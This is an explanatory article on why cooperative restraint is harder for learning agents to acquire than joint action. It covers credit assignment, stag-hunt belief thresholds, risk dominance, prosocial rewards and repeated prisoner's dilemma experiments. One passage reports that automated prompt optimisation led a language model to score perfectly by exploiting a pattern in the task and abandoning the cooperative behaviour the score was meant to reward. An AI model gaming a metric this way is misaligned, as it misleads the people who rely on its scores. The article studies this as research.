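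Better credit can also speed up the learning of joint action, but it doesn't remove relative overgeneralisation, because the agent still learns in the same direction on average. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own action leaves its average update unchanged. Kuba and colleagues use this result, as does *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose baselines average over the actions of a whole group. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) treats an ordinary shared reward as the case where the baseline is zero, and gives a condition under which a counterfactual baseline makes updates less noisy, and so learning faster.

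Counterfactual baselines don't remove all the noise either. Kuba and colleagues show that COMA removes the noise from teammates but leaves the noise from the agent's own exploration. They derived a baseline that minimises the total noise, and an approximate version made training steadier and more successful in simulated robots and the video game StarCraft II.

### Why restraint has a different credit problem

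Suppose ten crews fish the same water, and one leaves a tonne of fish that grows to two tonnes by the next season. If all ten then catch equal shares of those two tonnes, the crew that held back gets 0.2 tonnes for the tonne it gave up, and the other nine gain 1.8 tonnes between them. Even with perfect credit assignment, a crew that learns only from its own catch would learn that holding back left it 0.8 tonnes worse off.

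In practice the crew would struggle to detect even the 0.2, because it arrives a season later, mixed with the effects of weather and of everything the other crews did. If the restraint prevented a collapse, the crew sees only a normal next season, with no collapse to compare it with.

Rewarding agents for the group's total includes the benefits to others in the signal, but it also adds noise from teammates. Du and colleagues note that individual rewards are easier to learn from. Difference rewards can have both advantages if someone can calculate them. The table shows how much an agent changes the pair's combined payoff by cooperating instead of defecting.

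| Game | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Example prisoner's dilemma | +1 | +3 |
| Example stag hunt | +10 | −4 |

With this reward, cooperating is always better in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, an agent whose partner hunts hare still does better to hunt hare, so two agents can remain stuck hunting hare. Against a partner that chooses at random, hunting stag averages +3, so learning at least starts in the right direction. Crediting agents with their effect on the group can therefore solve a restraint problem completely but only ease a joint-action problem.

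But somebody has to choose that reward. When agents learn only from what they take for themselves, restraint is harder to learn than joint action, because a successful joint action rewards everyone who took part, usually at once, while restraint mostly benefits others later. Restraint is even harder to learn when delays are long, when groups are large, or when the resource has a threshold, so that one agent's restraint makes no visible difference in most seasons.

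### Leaving a key for someone else

*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2026) describes an experiment that separates the credit problem from the temptation to defect. Two agents share a four-by-four grid, and each has its own locked door. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its door, and both earn another 1 if both doors open within 150 steps. There is only one key, so whoever uses it first must drop it for the other.

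Each agent sees only the squares around it. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner has already used it and left it there, which is why Malenfant and Richards call leaving the key a hidden gift. Once an agent's own door is open, it gains nothing by keeping the key. The payoffs make leaving the key a joint action, since the larger reward requires both agents, but its benefit is delayed and unseen, as it is with restraint.

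Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning algorithms, all with some memory of earlier steps. The nine included COMA, methods that combine each agent's value into a team value, a method designed to explore better, and one in which agents exchanged messages. Each algorithm ran ten times, with 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the task. With all nine, trained agents opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. With some, agents learned to open their own door and then almost never dropped the key. With COMA and the methods that combine values, agents did worse and earned little even from their own doors.

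A policy-gradient agent could learn to carry a key to a door when alone, so the basic task was not the obstacle. Showing agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help, but showing each agent its own previous action did. With that addition, plain policy-gradient agents opened both doors far more often than random agents, though success still varied widely. COMA and two other team methods failed as before.

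Showing an agent its last action lets its memory connect dropping the key with the reward that follows. One past action was enough. Performance was worse with two or four, and about as good with eight or sixteen as with one. When the researchers shuffled the eight actions, success fell almost to zero, so the agents were relying on the order of the actions and not just on having more information.

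After an agent drops the key, the larger reward still depends on whether its partner picks it up and uses it, and that changes as the partner learns. Malenfant and Richards therefore added a correction term to the policy gradient, meant to account for how the collective reward shifts with the partner's policy. A "self-correction" version uses the agent's own policy in place of its partner's, on the grounds that both have the same best policy. This version doesn't need access to the partner, but it does need to know which part of the reward is collective.

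In longer runs of 26,000 episodes, policy-gradient agents reached fairly high success with or without the self-correction term, which mainly made their success steadier. Success was also steadier with the term than with LOLA, an older method that uses the partner's policy to anticipate the partner's learning. When the researchers reversed the term's sign, agents competed for the key and avoided dropping it. This is better evidence that the term affects cooperation than the smoother learning curves are.

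Joint success disappeared when agents received only the reward for their own door. It fell sharply but didn't disappear when they received only the reward for both doors, probably because they no longer got anything for learning the earlier steps. A bonus for dropping the key after using it sped up learning, but a penalty for holding on to it backfired, as agents seemed to avoid the key altogether.

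These results come from one very small task, and even the successful agents almost always failed when a random agent moved first in each episode. Still, the experiment shows that agents can fail to cooperate even when cooperation requires no sacrifice, simply because they don't learn what their own action achieved.

### Paying to warn a partner

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether language models would pay for information that helps someone else. Economists speak of moral hazard when people bear the cost of an effort that others can't observe. In a two-person team that splits its income equally, a worker whose effort costs 6 and adds 10 to the team's income gets back only 5, and so has a reason not to make the effort.

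In the main version of the game, each of two agents must choose among options with visible values. One option is secretly unsafe, and only the agent's partner can find out which. To do so, the partner pays 0.10 and gives up the chance to earn 0.35 from a task of its own. It can then post an anonymous warning. The team succeeds if both agents choose their best safe option.

Despite its name, the game is a stag hunt with these payoffs. If warnings work as intended, R = 0.55, T = 0.50, P = 0.35 and S = −0.10, and paying for information is worthwhile only if the partner does so more than 90% of the time. If the cost rises to between 0.15 and 0.30, T exceeds R and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid in 99% of cases at a cost of 0.15, in 78 to 80% at 0.20 and 0.25, and in 4% at 0.40. It often cooperated even when defecting alone would earn more than mutual cooperation,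 as if it were comparing what the pair would get if both paid with what they would get if neither did.

Without special training, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every episode, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 78%, Muse Spark 1.1 in 22%, and Claude Fable 5 in none. The best of 14 open-weight models succeeded in 27%, and eight never succeeded. Random valid choices succeeded about 12% of the time. Several models often gave answers in the wrong format, so some failures had little to do with cooperation.

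Another test fixed the partner's behaviour and varied the agent's own share of the team reward. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share was just below the level that made paying worthwhile, and always paid when it was just above. Fable 5 paid in 98% of cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, although it correctly identified the action with the higher payoff when asked, which suggests that identifying the better action and choosing it are separate abilities.

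Malenfant then used GEPA, an existing method that automatically rewrites prompts, to raise the models' game scores. Muse Spark's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but the model almost stopped paying for information because it had learned that the most valuable option was always the unsafe one. The score had rewarded this shortcut instead of the cooperation it was meant to encourage. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke the pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

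His alternative, CREDIT, replays each episode with and without the payment for information and compares the scores. If both agents pay and choose correctly, the score is 0.55. If one doesn't pay, the score is 0.20 when its partner guesses wrong and 0.775 when its partner guesses right. Paying therefore earns a credit of +0.35 if the partner would have guessed wrong, but −0.225 if it would have guessed right. To stop models from relying on patterns, CREDIT tests each visible situation with four different hidden answers and counts the worst result.

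The training has four stages:

1. The model learns when to pay for information, while the program supplies a correct warning and a partner that heeds it.
2. The program forces the payment, and the model learns to report what it found.
3. The program supplies a correct warning, and the model learns to act on it.
4. The model does everything itself.

The early stages keep a partner's mistakes from making a useful action look worthless. After this training, Muse Spark and Opus paid for information and succeeded in every test episode, even when the pattern changed. Three smaller models improved but reached success rates of only 26 to 66%, largely because they often failed to use the warnings. The counterfactual credit in the last stage probably mattered less than the earlier stages. Opus received zero credit in every validation case and had needed only one revised instruction, about when to pay.

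Malenfant also applied both methods to eight other games, using the small models Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B and optimising each agent's own payoff. For each game, the table gives a suitable measure in per cent, averaged over three runs, before training, after GEPA and after CREDIT. A dash marks a missing baseline.

| Game and measure | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum effort: both choose high effort | 0 / 0 / 33 | 0 / 99.5 / 65 |
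| Stag hunt: best choice for the situation | – / 99 / 93 | 54 / 98 / 99 |
| Threshold public goods: exactly enough given | – / 99 / 63 | 0 / 35 / 17 |
| Provision point: group welfare | 67 / 78 / 80 | 67 / 93 / 88 |
| Common-pool resource: efficient use | – / 90 / 88 | 2 / 20 / 21 |
| Gift exchange: efficient exchange | 0 / 100 / 100 | 6 / 67 / 82 |
| Trust game: best policy for the situation | – / 100 / 100 | 42 / 25 / 46 |
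| Sender–receiver: truthful reports | 22 / 74 / 55 | 28 / 43 / 63 |

CREDIT beat GEPA in seven of the 16 comparisons, lost in seven and tied in two, so its advantage in the warning game doesn't carry over reliably. OLMo-7B learned the stag hunt almost perfectly but used the common resource efficiently only a fifth of the time, which would suggest that restraint is harder. Qwen3-4B did well at both but mostly failed at minimum effort, a joint action in which high effort is worthwhile only if the partner matches it.

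Optimising for the group's welfare instead of the agent's own payoff did not reliably produce more restraint. OLMo-7B's efficient use of the common resource rose only to 24% with GEPA and 29% with CREDIT, while Qwen3-4B's fell to 64% and 72%. Each method had three runs, and results differed widely between runs, so the figures aren't reliable enough to rank the two kinds of cooperation.

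## When do learners in a stag hunt settle for the safe choice?

Two hunters who know all four payoffs of the stag hunt don't need to explore or assign credit, but they may still hunt hare. Each does better by hunting stag only if the other is likely enough to hunt it too. The payoffs determine how likely that has to be, and this threshold also largely predicts whether learners settle on stag or hare.

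### How sure must a hunter be?

Let q be the probability that an agent's partner cooperates. On average, cooperating earns the agent qR + (1 − q)S, and defecting earns it qT + (1 − q)P. Cooperating is at least as good when

q(R − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S)

The left side is what the agent gains by matching a cooperator, and the right side is what it loses by cooperating with a defector, each weighted by its probability. Solving for q gives the belief threshold, the lowest probability at which cooperating is the better choice:

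p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

In the example stag hunt, R − T is 1 and P − S is 6, so p* is 6/7, or about 0.86. A hunter who is 80% sure its partner will hunt stag still earns more on average from hares (2.6) than from stag (2.2).

Other stag hunts have much lower thresholds. The threshold is 0.5 in the milder version from Leibo and colleagues, where a lone stag hunter gets 0 instead of −5. It is 0.25 in Corrado and Hanna's game, and 2/3 in CORE Econ's game between two firms that each prefer to set a high price if the other does too. Raising R, the payoff for hunting stag together, also lowers the threshold, but in the example R would have to rise from 4 to 9 to bring it down to 0.5.

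The example prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold, because R − T is negative there and no value of q satisfies the condition.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways to rank the equilibria of a game. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every agent a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. In a stag hunt, this equilibrium is always joint hunting.

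Risk dominance depends on how much each agent loses by departing from an equilibrium alone. The equilibrium with the larger product of the two agents' losses is risk-dominant (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021, *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*). In the example stag hunt, an agent loses 1 if it switches to hare while its partner hunts stag, and 6 if it switches to stag while its partner hunts hare. The products are 1 for stag and 36 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant.

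In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one that is best when the partner is equally likely to choose either. Hare is therefore risk-dominant when p*, the probability of the partner hunting stag at which both actions have the same expected payoff, is above 0.5, and stag is risk-dominant when p* is below 0.5. In Corrado and Hanna's game, joint hunting is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, although researchers often call hare "the risk-dominant equilibrium" of the stag hunt in general.

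In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) use a simple learner to show why risk dominance matters. Each agent starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt stag, and chooses its best action given that belief. It raises the belief when its partner hunts stag and lowers it otherwise. If both agents start with beliefs above p*, both hunt stag, which gives each more reason to continue. If both start below p*, both hunt hare and lower their beliefs further. If they start on opposite sides of p*, the outcome depends on how quickly each updates its belief.

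The basin of attraction of an outcome is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Suppose the two agents' initial beliefs in the example stag hunt are random numbers between 0 and 1. Both beliefs are above 6/7 in only 2% of cases, both are below it in 73%, and they fall on opposite sides of it in about 24%. So hare has by far the larger basin, even though both agents would prefer the stag.

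### How often do policy-gradient learners hunt together?

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved a similar result for policy-gradient learners, which hold no explicit beliefs. Let x and y be the probabilities with which the two agents hunt stag. When the first agent raises x slightly, its average payoff changes at the rate

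(R − T)y − (P − S)(1 − y)

In the example stag hunt, this is 7y − 6. The first agent therefore learns to hunt stag more often only while y is above 6/7, and the second only while x is above 6/7. If x and y both start below 6/7, both probabilities fall until neither agent hunts stag.

Tang and colleagues let x and y start at random between 0 and 1. With e = (R − T)/(P − S), and e between 0 and 1, they show that the probability of reaching joint hunting is at most

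(2e + e²) / (1 + 2e + e²)

This bound is the chance that at least one agent starts at or above the belief threshold. The threshold, p*, equals 1/(1 + e), so the bound equals 1 − p*², where p*² is the chance that both agents start below the threshold. In the example, e is 1/6 and the bound is 13/49, or about 27%.

The true figure can be much lower, because the bound counts every pair that starts on opposite sides of the threshold as a success. If both agents follow the exact gradient at the same speed, a pair learns to hunt stag only if the average of x and y starts above p*. When p* is at least 0.5, this happens with probability 2(1 − p*)². The table shows both figures as the payoff for hunting alone falls, with R = 4, T = 3 and P = 1 throughout.

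| S | p* | Upper bound on joint hunting | Joint hunting with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.857 | 27% | 4% |
| −20 | 0.955 | 9% | 0.4% |
| −50 | 0.981 | 4% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 0.990 | 2% | 0.02% |

Real learners estimate the gradient from samples, so chance can move them across the boundary. Tang and colleagues trained agents on each of these four games ten times, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. The agents rarely learned to hunt together, and did so less often as S fell. Ten runs are too few to measure success rates of a few per cent, but the decline as S fell agrees with the theorem. Tang and colleagues also found that agents settled for the safe outcome in grid worlds and in the online game Agar.io.

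In the example prisoner's dilemma, the same expression becomes −2y − (1 − y), which is always between −2 and −1, so each agent learns to hold back less often whatever its partner does. Two learners without memory therefore never reach mutual restraint in the one-shot game if each starts with some chance of taking either action. By this standard, every stag hunt in the table is easier than the prisoner's dilemma, although the difference between 0.02% and zero would hardly matter in practice. Learners that remember earlier rounds face different thresholds, and *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) gives conditions under which between 1/16 and 3/4 of starting points lead to a particular conditional strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

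Agents that learn values instead of policies also learn to hunt together less often as the threshold rises. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the values in Q-learning, with 1,024 runs per game. The reward was 2 for hunting together and 1 for foraging, whatever the partner did. When the reward for hunting alone was −2, the threshold was 0.75 and 25.4% of pairs learned to hunt together. At −6, the threshold was 0.875 and 8.6% did. At −10, it was 0.917 and none did.

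Exploration probably contributed to these failures. Training began with ε at 0.3, so even an agent that favoured hunting foraged in 15% of rounds. Its partner could expect it to hunt 85% of the time, which made hunting the better choice at a threshold of 0.75 but the worse one at 0.875 or 0.917. By the time exploration had faded, many agents in the two harsher games had probably learned to forage.

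A favourable threshold doesn't guarantee success either. In another of the games, the payoff was 2 for matching on the better action, 1 for matching on the other, and 0 for a mismatch. The threshold was only 1/3, but just 56.8% of pairs reached the better outcome.

### Why larger groups need more confidence

Suppose ten agents can hunt a stag only if all ten take part. Each stag hunter gets 20 if the hunt succeeds and 0 if it fails, while an agent that chases hares gets 12 whatever the others do. Hunting stag is worthwhile if the other nine all turn up with probability at least 12/20, or 0.6. If they decide independently, each must turn up with probability at least about 0.945, because 0.945⁹ is about 0.6.

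With the same payoffs, an agent with one partner needs to be 60% sure that the partner will hunt the stag. In a group of five, it must be 88% sure of each of the others, and in a group of 100, 99.5% sure.

Random starting policies almost never meet this requirement. By the same reasoning as in Tang and colleagues' theorem, the ten agents can learn to hunt together only if at least one of them initially has an incentive to hunt more often. If each agent's starting probability of hunting is random, the chance of this is about one in 28 million, compared with 64% for two agents.

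Much of this difficulty comes from requiring everyone to take part. If seven of the ten hunters were enough, and each still got 20 for a successful hunt, an agent would need each of the others to turn up with a probability of only about 0.65.

Joint hunting is also harder to learn in larger groups when agents hunt in pairs, though the effect is smaller. Wang and colleagues had each agent choose one action to play against all the others and receive the average payoff. With a payoff of −6 for hunting alone, joint hunting fell from 8.6% of runs with two agents to 7.8% with three and 5.1% with four.

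### Rare mistakes in the long run

Agents that sometimes make mistakes can move from one equilibrium to another, so over a long enough time their starting point may no longer decide the outcome. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, used this idea in 1993 to predict which equilibrium would prevail. An outcome is stochastically stable if agents still spend a share of their time there even as the rate of mistakes approaches zero.

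Ten hunters play the example stag hunt against one another. Each looks at how many of the ten hunted stag last time and chooses the better action, but has a 1% chance of doing the opposite by mistake. If all are hunting stag, two simultaneous mistakes reduce the share of stag hunters to 80%, which is below the 6/7 needed to make stag the better choice, and everyone switches to hare. Once all are hunting hare, nine must make a mistake at the same time to bring the share back above 6/7.

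Two or more mistakes in the same round, enough to move the group from stag to hare, happen about once in 230 rounds. The nine or more needed to move it back happen about once in 10¹⁷ rounds. The group therefore spends nearly all its time hunting hare, and the imbalance grows as mistakes become rarer. In symmetric two-by-two games like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable because it takes fewer mistakes to reach than to leave.

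This prediction may take too long to come true to be useful. If 1,000 hunters follow the same rule and all start by hunting stag, 143 of them must make a mistake in the same round to end the joint hunt. At a 1% error rate, this would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ rounds on average. Over any realistic period, the starting point still determines which choice the hunters settle on.

Glenn Ellison pointed out in 1993 that the wait can be far shorter if agents respond only to their neighbours. Suppose the 1,000 hunters stand in a circle and each looks only at the hunter on either side. If two adjacent hunters chase hares by mistake, the hunter on each side of the pair sees one neighbour hunting stag and one chasing hares. Half is well below 6/7, so they switch too, and hare hunting spreads around the circle.

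The prediction also depends on how agents learn. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) compares two learning rules in a two-stage stag hunt. The two agents earned 3.75 each only if both chose stag at both stages, and 1 each if both chose hare.

Under the first rule, log-linear learning, one agent at a time reconsiders its action and usually picks the one with the higher payoff given the other agent's current action. The probability of picking a worse action gradually shrinks. Over 100 trials of 10,000 updates each, the agents came to choose hare almost all the time, as the theory predicts.

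The second rule, from earlier work by Marden and colleagues, has each agent store a label, "content" or "discontent". A content agent nearly always repeats its last action. A discontent agent picks at random, and the higher the reward it then receives, the more likely it is to become content. Since agents are most likely to keep repeating actions that earn high rewards, the rule favours the outcome with the highest total reward. In the same game, agents using this rule came to choose stag.

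Marden's rule can select outcomes that aren't equilibria. In the example prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff (6, compared with 5 or 2 for the other outcomes), so the rule favours mutual restraint in the long run. Agents can reach such outcomes because they don't simply switch to whichever action gives them a higher payoff, and because their label carries information from one round to the next. The guarantees of Zhang and colleagues cover only what happens eventually, not how many rounds that takes, and in games with several stages their method requires each agent to observe the others' actions.

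### Do people follow the same pattern?

Results from human experiments match the theory about the effect of group size. In a 1990 study, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had people choose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each step up in the group's lowest effort added 20 cents to everyone's payoff, and each step up in a person's own effort cost that person 10 cents. Raising one's effort by a step was worthwhile only if there was at least a 50% chance that everyone else was working harder. In a group of 15, that requires about 95% confidence that each of the others is doing so.

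In groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest effort soon fell to 1 and stayed there, but most pairs that stayed together reached the highest effort. The partners in those pairs could also influence each other from round to round, so group size may not explain the whole difference.

The size of stag's basin predicts what people do more reliably than risk dominance does. Pedro Dal Bó, Guillaume Fréchette and Jeongbin Kim (2021) combined eight earlier stag-hunt experiments with a new one that varied the payoffs more systematically. People hunted stag more often when it was risk-dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to do so. More people chose stag as its basin grew. This suggests that each reduction in the threshold p* makes people somewhat more likely to hunt stag, whether or not it crosses 0.5.

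### Caring about the partner's reward

Changing what an agent tries to maximise can lower the threshold. Peysakhovich and Lerer define a prosocial agent as one that maximises (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's. At α = 0.5, the agent gives both rewards equal weight.

In the example stag hunt, a mismatch gives one agent −5 and the other 3. An agent that weights both payoffs equally values this outcome at −1 in either role, so its belief threshold is 2/7 instead of 6/7. If both agents follow exact gradients from random starting policies, the chance of joint hunting changes as follows.

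| Prosocial agents (α = 0.5) | Chance of joint hunting |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| One | 37% |
| Both | 84% |

A single prosocial agent helps because it will hunt stag even when it is less confident that its partner will too, which gives its selfish partner more reason to hunt stag. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that if either agent's α is high enough, learning always leads to joint hunting. In the example, this happens when α reaches 0.75, because the agent then hunts stag even with a partner that always chases hares, and the partner learns to join in. However, Peysakhovich and Lerer advise against going above 0.5 in more complex games, where an agent that cares mainly about others may harm itself without benefiting the group.

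In experiments with a two-player stag hunt, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, although neither guaranteed success. Prosocial rewards also helped in several grid games and an Atari game.

With five agents, making one agent prosocial could make a large difference when the other four each played only with that agent, because their best actions depended on it alone. When all five played with one another, or when the lowest effort determined everyone's reward, even several prosocial agents sometimes failed to help.

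In the prisoner's dilemma example, a prosocial agent that weights both players' rewards equally does better to cooperate whatever its partner does, as with difference rewards. But a selfish partner still does better to defect, which earns it 5 and leaves the prosocial agent with 0. An agent that cares about others can lead a selfish partner into joint action and benefit from it, but in a one-shot restraint game it only makes itself easy to exploit.

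### Gifts, altered payoffs and foresight

Requiring agents to care about one another may not be possible when different people control them. Wang and colleagues instead let each agent give its partner 10 points of its own reward along with its usual action. Giving never benefits the giver in a single round, so agents eventually stop, and the game's equilibria remain the same.

| Payoff for hunting alone | Joint hunting without gifts | Joint hunting with gifts |
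|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped most where hunting was riskiest, and slightly reduced success in the mildest game. Wang and colleagues describe gifts as a way to reduce the partner's risk. But in a single round the partner receives the gift whichever action it chooses, so the gift can't change its belief threshold. The effect must come from how learning unfolds. As agents learn to avoid giving gifts, which lower their own payoff, they change how often they hunt. This may move some pairs into the basin of joint hunting and others out of it, which would explain why success was close to 20% at all three levels of risk. In further tests, larger risks required larger gifts.

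Tang and colleagues' remedy, reward randomisation, draws several sets of payoffs at random, trains a pair of agents on each, and tests all the pairs in the original game. It then keeps the best pair and, if necessary, trains it further on the original payoffs. Joint hunting is easy to learn in many of the altered games, and once both agents hunt stag, they have no reason to stop when the original payoffs return.

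Tang and colleagues prove that if each payoff is a random number between −1 and 1, N attempts have at least a 1 − 0.6ᴺ chance of producing a stag-hunting pair. Ten attempts therefore succeed more than 99% of the time, however harsh the original game is, while ten ordinary restarts with S = −100 succeed at most 18% of the time. Training on altered payoffs could also produce a pair that cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but further training on the original payoffs would teach both agents to defect.

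Agents can also enlarge the basin by anticipating how their partners learn. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, compared ordinary policy gradients with a method that takes into account how an agent's present behaviour will affect its partner's later updates. They started pairs from each point on a 21 × 21 grid of policies in a stag hunt. Joint hunting emerged from 27.0% of these points with ordinary learning and from 42.6% with the new method. (The first figure is a measured basin, and its similarity to the 27% bound above is a coincidence.)

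The improvement came from anticipating the partner's learning, as anticipating the agent's own learning made little difference. Because the correction can also shift where learning settles, Shcherbinin and colleagues suggest switching it off once the agents are cooperating. In their stag hunt this hardly affected the success rate, which was 42.5% when the correction was switched off and 41.25% when it was left on.

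### Attitudes to risk

An agent that dislikes variable rewards will find hunting stag less attractive than its average payoff suggests. A common model of this replaces an action's average reward with (1/β) ln E[exp(βr)], where r is the reward and E is the average over what the partner might do. A negative β gives extra weight to bad results, and a positive β to good ones. As β approaches 0, the formula becomes the ordinary average. Using this formula in the example stag hunt changes the belief threshold considerably.

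| Attitude to risk | β | p* |
|---|---|---|
| Averse | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.86 |
| Seeking | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Strongly seeking | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, reach the same conclusion about risk aversion using a different measure. Engineers often make agents risk-averse to protect them from unpredictable partners, but in a stag hunt this raises the threshold and makes joint action harder to sustain. Ganguly and colleagues also point out that learning is least reliable near the threshold. In the example, stag and hare both have an average reward of about 2.7 there, but stag's reward has a standard deviation of 3.1. A few unlucky rounds can therefore lead an agent to give up on a partner that was only exploring.

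Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, observed the effect in a stag hunt on a 9 × 9 grid. Hunting stag together gave each player 4, hunting hare always gave 2, and hunting stag alone gave nothing. These payoffs put the threshold at 0.5, so a small change in risk aversion could change which choice a pair learned. The less risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stag and earned a team return of nearly 60, while the most risk-averse pairs settled for hare and earned about 20. Unlike the learners that Tang and colleagues studied, these pairs did not learn independently, because the training method calculated an equilibrium at every step.

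Caution helped when a partner was unreliable. When Gonzales and colleagues made one partner sometimes repeat a fixed action regardless of the situation, pairs that hunted stag lost a much larger share of their return than pairs that hunted hare. Whether risk aversion is a mistake therefore depends on how reliable the partners will be after training.

Seeking risk should help agents find joint action, much as hysteretic learning does by giving less weight to bad results. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a learning method on the formula above with a positive β. It reports that, in games where all agents share the same reward, this method coordinates more reliably than risk-neutral learning or earlier optimistic methods. No value of β produces restraint in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because defecting earns a higher reward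 whatever the partner does.

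## How can restraint last when breaking it pays?

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent always earns more by defecting, which means breaking its restraint. If the same two agents expect to meet again and can remember earlier rounds, defecting may also lower the agent's later payoffs, because its partner can respond by defecting too. The agent then has to weigh one larger payoff now against smaller ones later.

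### How likely must another round be?

Suppose that after each round of the example prisoner's dilemma, another follows with probability d. If the agents instead knew the number of rounds in advance, restraint would not last, at least in theory. Both would defect in the last round, because no later round remains in which to punish them. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, they have no reason to hold back in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

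Under a conditional strategy, an agent's action depends on what others did before. One of the simplest is grim trigger, in which an agent cooperates until its partner defects and then always defects. The obvious alternative is to defect every time.

An agent that earns x in every round earns x/(1 − d) in total on average, because the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − d). Two agents that both use grim trigger therefore earn 3/(1 − d) each. An agent that always defects against such a partner earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later one, or 5 + d/(1 − d) in total. It gains nothing by defecting if

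3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so restraint is an equilibrium when d is at least 0.5. In any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This assumes that the partner is certain to use grim trigger. Suppose instead that the partner is equally likely to use grim trigger or to defect every time. Against a constant defector, grim trigger earns 0 once and then 1 per round, or d/(1 − d), while defecting earns 1/(1 − d). Grim trigger does at least as well on average if

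3/(1 − d) + d/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d) + 1/(1 − d)

This simplifies to 3 + d ≥ 6 − 4d, so restraint becomes risk-dominant once d reaches 0.6. The general condition is d ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S). Unlike the first condition, it includes S, the payoff of an agent that cooperates alone.

### Restraint becomes a stag hunt

At d = 0.9, two agents play ten rounds on average. Their expected totals then look like this, with the payoff of the agent choosing the row:

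| Total at d = 0.9 | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Use grim trigger | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

These payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt, so each agent does best to match its partner. Trusting a partner who also trusts gains 16 (30 − 14), and trusting one who defects loses 1 (10 − 9). Trusting is therefore the better choice when an agent believes the probability that its partner will also trust is above 1/17, or about 0.06. The loss is small because an agent using grim trigger trusts a defector for only one round.

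When an agent expects fewer rounds, it needs much more confidence in its partner to make the same choice. The minimum confidence is 0.2 at d = 0.75, 0.5 at d = 0.6, and 1, or certainty, at d = 0.5.

Repetition therefore removes the temptation to defect, but each agent now needs assurance that the other will cooperate. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of experiments with people, describes repeated games with a high enough d as "in a way, coordination games". Each agent can hold back on its own, but lasting restraint is in one respect a joint action, because both must adopt a strategy that benefits each of them only if the other adopts it too.

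### Which condition do people follow?

If repeated restraint is a stag hunt, people should often fail to achieve it even where it is an equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) derived a stricter requirement for d than the usual equilibrium condition and found that the stricter requirement predicted people's behaviour well.

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. By the seventh repeated game, 56% of people cooperated in the first round when restraint was risk-dominant, compared with 16% when it was not. Where restraint was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as they do in one-shot games.

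An earlier experiment shows how the belief threshold matters. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, changing partners after every game. They fixed the payoffs T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and varied R and d. The table also gives the share of first-round choices that were cooperative, over all the games.

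| d | R | Belief threshold | Cooperation in first rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | none (not an equilibrium) | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.72 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.81 | 26% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.16 | 85% |

Apart from the two games with the highest thresholds, cooperation rose as the threshold fell. The differences grew as players gained experience. Between the first ten rounds of a session and rounds 111 to 120, cooperation at the start of a game fell from 29% to 5.5% where restraint was not an equilibrium, fell from 31% to 22% where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, and rose from 47% to 71% where it was both.

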